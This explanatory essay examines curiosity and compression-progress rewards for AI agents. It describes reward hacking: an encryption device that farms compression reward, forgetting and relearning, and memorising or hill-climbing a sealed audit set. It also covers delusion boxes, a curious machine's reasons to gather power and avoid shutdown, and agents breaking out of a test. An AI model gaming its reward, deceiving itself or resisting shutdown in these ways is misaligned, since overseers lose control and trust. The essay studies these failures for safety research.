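At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the goal to give an intelligent machine, because it would lead the machine to do science and make art. A live report in The New Atlantis found the talk thought-provoking but also "a great example of metaphor gone awry". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had a more specific objection. He suggested that a machine with this goal would instead build a device that does the following:

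1. It picks a random key that the machine can't see.
2. It uses the key to encrypt a very regular stream, such as a million 0s, and shows the machine the result.
3. It reveals the key.

Until the third step, the stream looks like static, and the machine's compressor needs about a million bits to store it. Afterwards, it needs only the key, the name of the cipher and an instruction to write a million 0s, which might take 300 bits with a 256-bit key. The machine earns a reward of nearly a million bits, compared with 772 for discovering the cycle on the pattern screen. It can then start again with a new key, without ever learning anything useful outside the device.

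An ideal compressor would get no reward from the device, but a real one would have to search about 10^77 possible keys to find the short description by itself. Penalizing computation would hardly help, since decrypting a stream with a known key takes little work.

One reply is that valuing compression is fine, and the mistake is letting the machine produce the data it is rewarded for compressing. A physicist also looks for short descriptions, but she can't make the planets follow a secret code and then reveal it to her. I think this reply is right, but it means the reward needs a condition that the original formula lacks. Yudkowsky's broader point also still holds. People who propose a goal for a machine tend to picture the ways of pursuing it that they would like, and overlook whatever would score highest. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good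 guide once someone tries hard to maximise it.

### Scoring progress on sealed data

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, work out when a reward for progress can be trusted. They score the agent's model on an audit set, a fixed set of test data that the agent can't choose, change or inspect, although it may receive scores based on them.

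Let M_t be the agent's model after t updates, and let E(M_t) be the average surprisal of the audit data under that model. The reward for an update is the fall in this audit loss:

r_t = E(M_{t−1}) − E(M_t)

If an update makes the predictions worse, the reward is negative. Adding up the rewards for T updates gives:

[E(M_0) − E(M_1)] + [E(M_1) − E(M_2)] + … + [E(M_{T−1}) − E(M_T)] = E(M_0) − E(M_T)

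When the rewards are added up, every audit loss between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the loss goes from 1.0 to 0.6, up to 0.9, and down to 0.4, the rewards are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.5. They add up to 0.6, which is the improvement from 1.0 to 0.4. Potential-based bonuses, which leave the best task policy unchanged, rely on the same cancellation.

Average surprisal can't fall below zero, so the total reward can't exceed the starting loss, however long the agent runs. Mittal and Gupta also checked the main steps with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The algebra is very simple, and the paper is mostly useful for showing which conditions the result depends on.

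The proof assumes that every reward counts fully, but most reinforcement learning agents discount later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a penalty that comes 100 steps after an equal reward cancels only 37% of it. An agent could therefore earn a net reward by learning something and later forgetting it. Its total reward would still be limited, because rewards for relearning are discounted too, and the discounted total can't exceed the starting loss.

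### The allowance for a finite audit set

The true audit loss E is an average over all the data that the audit is meant to represent. In practice, the program has a sample of n examples and measures the average loss on those, Ê. Let Δ be the largest difference between Ê and E for any model that the agent could reach. The measured rewards cancel in the same way, so only the first and last models matter. At worst, the sample makes the first model look worse than it is by Δ and the last model look better by Δ:

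total measured reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

The allowance of 2Δ doesn't grow with the number of updates. If the agent's model is always one of N possible models, and the loss on each example is between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

Δ ≤ R × √[log(2N/δ) / (2n)]

Suppose there are 1,000 possible models and 512 audit examples, and the loss is capped at R = 4.6, as in the paper's experiments. With 95% probability, the allowance is at most about 0.94, a large part of the 4.6 that an agent could earn. Reducing the allowance to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples. In a test with a limited set of models, the measured Δ shrank in proportion to n^−0.527, close to the n^−0.5 in the formula.

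The allowance is much larger for a neural network. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so by the same formula it would take about 12 billion audit examples to bring the allowance down to 0.2. Counting every setting is crude, and finer measures of a network's flexibility can give a smaller number. But if a network can memorise the audit set, the formula no longer gives a useful limit.

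### How much reward noise can give

The audit loss, like the surprise reward, includes the irreducible entropy. The rest of the loss is the divergence of the model's forecasts from the true probabilities. This divergence is never negative, so the loss can't fall below the entropy. The total reward from a noisy source is therefore at most the starting loss minus the entropy.

On static, an agent that starts by giving 0 and 1 equal chances can't get any reward, because its average loss already equals the entropy, 1 bit per symbol. An agent that starts 90% sure that the next symbol will be a 1 has an average loss of 1.74 bits. It can get a total reward of 0.74 bits by learning that both symbols are equally likely, and then the reward stops.

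### How the guarantee fails

If a designer rewards improvements and ignores setbacks, so that an agent isn't punished for temporary ones, the agent can collect rewards by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing. For example, if the audit loss alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent earns 0.2 each time it relearns what it forgot, without ever ending up better than before. Rewarding the absolute change, as Chartouny and colleagues recommend for learning progress, gives the agent 0.4 per cycle, because it is also rewarded for forgetting. In Mittal and Gupta's test, the ordinary rewards added up to −0.07, so the model had become slightly worse. With setbacks ignored, they added up to 1.42.

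The guarantee also fails if the program scores each update on data that the agent selected. An agent could practise one skill while another got worse, and its score would only reflect the skill it was practising. In the test, the reward on the agent's own data was about 29 or 30, while the loss on the sealed audit fell by about 0.73, so the reward overstated the agent's progress by a factor of about 40.

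The overstatement was as large at the lowest level of bias in the data as at a medium level, so it doesn't depend on especially misleading data. It likely arises because the program scores each update on a different test. If a later update undoes an earlier gain, the program may never test the earlier skill again, and so never subtract the loss. Csaky's version of learning progress also has this problem, because the agent's actions influence the later observations that serve as its test.

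A third way to cheat is to memorise the audit set. When the researchers trained a model directly on 24 audit examples, its measured progress was 2.39, but its loss on fresh examples rose by 1.50.

An agent can even learn the audit set without seeing it, if it gets enough scores. Suppose a student can retake the same true-or-false test as often as he likes but sees only his total mark. If he changes one answer at a time and keeps each change that raises the mark, he will eventually get a perfect score without reading the questions. Mittal and Gupta let a program try something similar, with 8,000 scores from an audit set of 200 examples. Its measured progress exceeded its progress on fresh data by 3.24, about twice the allowance of 1.64, and the gap was larger than the allowance in all 20 runs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the attack must have reached models for which the audit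 set was a less accurate guide than the allowance requires.

Scoring each update on a fresh sample reduced the gap to 1.37, slightly below the allowance. Rounding the scores, releasing only one score, or using the Ladder, a method designed for public machine learning leaderboards, reduced it to zero. A larger audit set also helped. The gap from the attack always exceeded the allowance with up to 800 examples and never did with 3,200 or more.

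These defences give the agent less information, which makes the reward harder to learn from. An agent that gets only one score at the end faces the same problem as in the blind cliff walk. Rounding has a similar drawback, because the progress from a single update is often small enough to round to zero.

### A comparison on grid puzzles

Mittal and Gupta compared the audit reward with other rewards for choosing what to study. A model had to learn puzzles in which a rule turns one coloured grid into another. The puzzles came from 24 families, each with its own rule, and another 8 contained only random noise. At each of 5,000 training steps, a separate algorithm picked a family, favouring those that had earned more reward but always leaving some chance for the others. The researchers changed only the reward this algorithm received. They also tried three fixed ways of choosing families.

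| Reward or rule for choosing | Final accuracy | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reward | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| RND | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| ICM | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |
| Evenly at random | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Each family in turn | 0.371 | 25.0% |
| Only learnable families | 0.391 | 0% |

*Averages over 20 runs. Accuracy is the share of active grid cells that the model gets right.*

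Prediction error did badly because, as usual, it led the agent to train too much on noise. Half of the training went to noise, although only a quarter of the families were noise. The audit reward beat prediction error in all 20 runs and RND in 17 of them.

The audit reward beat choosing families at random by only 0.011. With 20 runs of each, luck is unlikely to explain the difference, but a difference this small would hardly matter in practice. The test also left little room to do better. An agent that was told which families were noise reached only 0.391, and the audit reward closed most of the small gap between random choice and that score.

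It is harder to say why the audit reward led in accuracy. Mittal and Gupta concede that the lead is narrow and consider its avoidance of noise the more robust result. But it still spent 21.9% of its training on noise, compared with 25% for random choice. ICM spent less on noise and ended up much less accurate, so it must have chosen badly among the learnable families. The audit reward probably helped at least partly by choosing better among these families.

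The audit reward also had information that the other rewards lacked. The researchers measured final accuracy on audit data, and the audit reward shows which families improve predictions on such data. RND and prediction error don't provide that feedback. A fairer comparison would give every method some access to test scores, for example to tune how often it picks each family.

The paper is a preprint. Its agents choose puzzle families rather than act in a world, so their choices don't move them to a new place or close off any options, as actions in a maze can. The experiments therefore don't show whether an exploring agent could work out which of its many actions led to a later fall in audit loss.

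### Who chooses the audit set?

If a designer builds an audit set from the blank and static screens, an agent earns nothing for learning the pattern screen, because the audit loss doesn't change. If the audit set contains a thousand telephone numbers, the agent earns a reward for learning them. The designer's choice of audit set therefore determines what counts as knowledge, much as the list of textbook ideas did for FERMAT.

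This makes the audit reward look a lot like a task reward. The agent computes it from changes in its own model, but someone outside decides what the model should predict. Mittal and Gupta accept part of this point, writing that their guarantee doesn't show that the audit covers everything a designer cares about, or that an agent that meets it is safe.

A more practical problem is that an audit set can reward an agent for learning about the far rooms of an unfamiliar building only if someone has already collected data from those rooms. In many of the cases where curiosity would help most, no such data exists. A designer could use data from similar buildings instead, but this would reward only general knowledge about doors and corridors, not what is particular to this building.

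Measured progress may also differ from what a designer expects. Suppose a model gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right but is always 99% sure of its answer. Its average surprisal is 2.00 bits. If it lowers its confidence to 70%, its surprisal falls to 0.88 bits, and it earns a reward of 1.12 bits without getting any more answers right. This is real progress, since the model's confidence is now a better guide to how far to trust its answers, but a designer who counted only correct answers wouldn't see it.

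The audit reward doesn't count the model's length, so an agent that replaced a thousand recordings of doors with one short routine would earn nothing unless its predictions also improved. But the cancellation works for any quantity that depends only on the agent's current state, so a designer could add a storage penalty to the audit loss and reward reductions in the total. An agent that filled its memory with useless data and then deleted it would lose as much reward by filling the memory as it gained by clearing it.

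### Back to the encryption device

If the designer fixes the audit set before the machine builds Yudkowsky's device, the set contains none of the device's output. Learning a key then leaves the audit loss unchanged, so the reward falls from nearly a million bits to zero. Even if the audit set happened to contain one encrypted stream, the machine could earn a reward for learning that stream's key only once, and learning new keys would earn nothing.

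The protection depends on keeping the audit set fixed, but a fixed set can't reward the agent for learning about anything outside it, including things nobody had thought of at the start. A designer might therefore want to update the set. But if the new data came from the agent's surroundings, they could include the device's latest streams, and the agent would again earn a reward for learning each new key.

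The theorem gives less protection against H59. It assumes that the agent can't alter the audit, but EURISKO's rules could change any part of the program until Lenat protected some of it. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover agents that deceive themselves by changing what they observe. Even an audit that the agent can't alter only limits the total reward, and doesn't determine which part of the system earned it. H59 added its name to conjectures that other rules had made, so it could have received some of the credit even if EURISKO's total score had been correct.

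## Would a strongly curious machine be safe?

A machine can do harm even when it earns its curiosity reward as intended. Theorists have studied this possibility by imagining an agent whose only goal is knowledge. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced the first version as a halfway point between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable world and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI is an ideal agent that uses these predictions to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Orseau's agent instead chooses the actions from which it will learn the most about its world.

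The agent gives each possible world a weight, and each observation rules out the worlds that would have produced something else. If h is its history so far and ρ(h) is the total weight of the worlds that still fit, its goal is to maximise:

u(h) = −ρ(h)

For example, suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds. An observation that rules out half of them lowers the remaining weight from 1 to 1/2. After four observations that each rule out half of the remaining worlds, only the true world is left, with a weight of 1/16.

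This measure suits only worlds without randomness. In Muehlhauser's 2013 interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau says that his 2011 agent has the noisy TV problem. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) solves this by having the agent maximise its expected information gain. *AIXIjs* (2017) confirms in a small grid world that such an agent doesn't get stuck on noise. Orseau and colleagues show that it also avoids actions leading to inescapable traps and learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

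### Why it has little reason to fool itself

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between an agent's sensors and the world. The agent can program the box to change its observations however it likes. The box stands for any similar shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out rewards.

An agent that seeks reward will program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will start using the box no later than when it believes the box exists with probability above 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds for r̄ = 0.5. An agent with a fixed goal will show itself the observations that count as success. An agent that seeks correct predictions will show itself something easy to predict, which amounts to building its own dark room.

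The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box. Suppose 8 of the 16 worlds contain one. If the agent programs the box to show a row of 0s and the 0s appear, the agent can rule out the 8 worlds without a box, so the remaining weight falls to 1/2. But the other 8 worlds all show the same 0s, so the agent can't narrow them down further without looking at the real world. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent can't give itself new knowledge this way because it already knows what it would be putting in.

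Ring and Orseau make this argument for an ideal agent that already knows how its world will respond, and they only expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They conclude that the agent won't use the box constantly, so it might still use it occasionally. They also assume unlimited computing power. A real machine could have the box display the results of a long calculation and be surprised by them, even though it wrote the program itself. Yudkowsky's encryption device exploits the same limit on computing power.

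Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it would stay interested in the real world. That is a good reason to expect the agent to keep learning, but we can't infer from that interest how it would treat the people it learns about.

### Exploration that ends in ruin

An agent can avoid a trap only if it has some reason to expect one. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent that explores enough will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated if that always remains possible.

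Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about "asymptotically optimal" agents. In every computable world, such an agent's expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap meets this modest standard if nothing better is possible from there. Much research on reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and show that, for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

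The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent presses a red button only five times, although it keeps getting the chance to press it again.
2. There is a computable world that is identical to the real one up to that point, but where the sixth press brings the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never presses the button a sixth time, so it sees the same things in both worlds. In the second world, it keeps missing the best possible reward.
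4. It is therefore not optimal in every computable world. An agent that is must keep pressing the button, and must keep trying every other computable plan that it has the chance to carry out.

If each attempt at one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

The proof assumes that the real world doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time would be ruined even without this assumption. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts, seeking only information during each burst, as the knowledge-seeking agent does.

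The theorem covers any event that the agent's observations would reveal, although people usually explain it in terms of the agent's own destruction. A fire in the building where the agent works could be such an event, so the danger extends beyond the agent.

However, the theorem doesn't specify when ruin would occur, and it applies only to agents whose guarantee covers even very strange worlds. In the comments on Cohen's forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that he knows the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so he doesn't need to explore so exhaustively. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

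An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee and exploring only when it expects to benefit. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, and the agent initially assigns "forever" a probability of 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action on the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try would then be worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent never tries again. This behaviour seems sensible, but how much such an agent explores depends on its initial beliefs, which may be badly wrong about where the dangers are.

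### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a trusted mentor. Most of the time, it takes the actions that it expects to earn the most reward. When it could learn enough by watching the mentor, it may let the mentor choose instead. Its chance of doing so at each step is:

chance of deferring = sum over m of [1/(m(m + 1))] × average of min(1, η × G/m)

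Here G is the information the agent expects to gain from m steps of the mentor's choices, and η (eta) sets how readily it defers. The weights for stretches of 1, 2 and 3 steps are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, and all the weights sum to 1. The formula averages over the last m possible starting points so that the agent doesn't stop deferring partway through a useful stretch.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, as long as it gives little weight to the very distant future. They also prove that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and deferring at a steady rate forever would require an infinite amount.

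Mentee was tested in a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The comparison mostly shows the value of a mentor who knows the traps, since the other agents had none.

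Mentee can still ruin itself when it acts on its own, if it mistakes a dangerous action for a safe one. It is also guaranteed only to match the mentor, so if the best course of action is one the mentor would never try, Mentee may never discover it.

### The "maximally curious" proposal

In July 2023, Elon Musk, who had just founded the AI company xAI, suggested that curiosity could make AI safe. He said that a maximally curious AI would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and added that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this approach to programming morality into a machine, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also feared that a machine trained to be good could easily become the opposite.

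Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes these remarks and argues that the plan would be dangerous if it worked. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually suffer for it. A curious machine might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also learn what it wanted to know about people and then move on, as an agent rewarded for learning progress leaves the pattern screen.

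Musk compared Earth with Mars, but a machine would have to compare people living freely with every other use of the same matter and energy. It might learn more per unit of energy by scanning people once and running simulations, or by replacing a city with a particle accelerator. A knowledge-seeking machine would have some reason to protect people while it could still learn from them, but that reason would weaken once it had copied the information it needed. The copy would go out of date as people produced new ideas, but the machine would still have no reason to care whether they were happy or free.

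Alexander's second objection is that nobody knows how to give a machine exactly this goal. An AI rewarded in training for exploring jungles and distant moons might instead learn the goal of knowing where every atom in the solar system is. It could achieve that by emptying the solar system, since there would be nothing left to be unsure about. The knowledge-seeking agent wouldn't do this, because its goal is to gain information and an empty world offers hardly any. But training rewards behaviour, and both goals could lead to the same behaviour until the machine became powerful enough to empty the solar system.

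Musk has also described the aim as truth-seeking. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all would be lethal, because happy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. It also notes that xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that Grok then called itself "MechaHitler". This is a good example of an instruction having unintended effects, but it's weak evidence about curiosity because the instruction was about political speech.

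### Curiosity as an end or a means

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that designers will probably need a curiosity drive to train a capable agent in a complex environment, but that the drive makes the agent less safe. He imagines an AI that could save him from a burning house but is also curious about how people behave when they're on fire. The more the AI cares about satisfying its curiosity, the less he can rely on it to rescue him. He suggests that designers might be able to switch the drive off once the AI is intelligent enough to see when information would be useful. People already read boring books because they expect the information to be useful, even though they're more curious about almost anything else.

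Soares goes further in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He separates three things that people call curiosity: a pleasure that we value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave us, and a set of useful behaviours such as noticing surprises and looking for explanations. A capable AI will probably need the behaviours, but it could work out that they are useful without having the drive or valuing the pleasure. Similarly, a robot sent to fetch coffee can avoid walking in front of a truck without fearing death, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were hit.

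In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the essayist Gwern argues that some machines may not need much curiosity. He says learners become curious only if they have an environment with something to discover, a way to use the discovery, a memory to keep it in, and a long enough life to benefit from it. Robots that share everything they learn could avoid some of these constraints. Each robot could act on a single hypothesis until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the others could learn from the result. No robot in such a fleet would need to be curious, but a robot that acts on an untested hypothesis until it is destroyed is hardly safer than a curious one.

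A commenter on Soares's essay grants that a superintelligent machine could arrive at curious behaviour through planning, but objects that designers first have to produce such a machine. Curiosity drives help with this by letting an agent improve through free play. The dispute is therefore mainly about training, and Agent57's mixed results with curiosity partly support each side.

Whether an agent values information as an end or as a means matters most for safety when its task is finished. An agent that seeks information only to repair a bridge has no reason to keep investigating once it knows how, while one that values information for itself does, and may continue even if this damages the bridge. Seeking information as a means can still be dangerous, because an agent with a harmful or badly specified task will also look for whatever helps with it.

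### Would curiosity lead a machine to seek power?

Better sensors give a machine more to observe, more computing power helps it make sense of what it observes, and more control lets it run more experiments. Suppose a machine learns 10 bits a day and could spend 10 days building a sensor that doubles this rate, learning nothing in the meantime. Over 15 days, it would learn 150 bits without the sensor and 100 with it. Over 100 days, the totals would be 1,000 without it and 1,800 with it. The sensor is worth building if the machine plans more than 20 days ahead.

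The machine also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would lose 1,000 of the 1,800 bits if people shut it down on day 50. Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion for agents whose code the environment can rewrite. Their knowledge-seeking agent doesn't value survival for its own sake, but it must prevent changes to its code to keep choosing its actions intelligently.

A machine with a different goal, such as making as many paper clips as possible, would also have reasons to acquire resources and stay switched on. Curiosity may give a machine these reasons more directly, because a new sensor starts helping it learn as soon as the sensor works, and it is hard to say when a machine has learned enough.

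The strength of the pressure to expand depends on the reward. If there are only 1,000 bits to learn and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the machine gains nothing by building a sensor, because it will learn them all anyway. It does gain if later rewards are discounted and the sensor speeds up learning, or if the sensor reveals something it could not otherwise observe, which increases the total it can learn. Penalizing observation and computation, as Csaky's objective does, makes expansion less attractive, but the machine will still expand if it expects the extra learning to outweigh the penalty.

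The case for this pressure is based more on theory than on observation. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that AI agents which had broken out of a test seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, but this doesn't show that a curiosity reward caused the behavior.

### Keeping exploration within limits

Designers can also restrict what an agent may do to satisfy its curiosity. Cohen and colleagues list several proposals for safer exploration. One allows only actions that the agent can probably undo, so a robot may walk through a door that opens from both sides but not jump down a shaft. This protects people only if the agent's definition of undoing an action includes restoring their condition as well as its own. Another allows only actions that probably lead to situations like those the agent already knows, which works directly against a novelty bonus.

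An agent can also practise in a simulator, as some driving systems do, but it will learn only about the dangers the simulator includes. Alternatively, a person can watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee if the person can recognise the danger in time, because it leaves the agent otherwise free to act. But a person may avoid a complicated and dangerous series of actions only because they would never think of it, and they may not see the danger when a machine begins it.

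Vanessa Kosoy studied a stricter rule that avoids this problem. Her agent takes an action in a situation only if it has seen its mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total loss compared with the best policy stays finite. But the rule requires situations to repeat exactly, so it has the same difficulty as counting visits to video game screens.

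In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander proposes limiting the goal instead, by building a machine that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be as curious as possible, then order it to stop if it started dissecting people. A machine built to be curious above all else would have no reason to obey the order to stop. His proposal depends on machines reliably following orders, which he notes researchers had not yet achieved.
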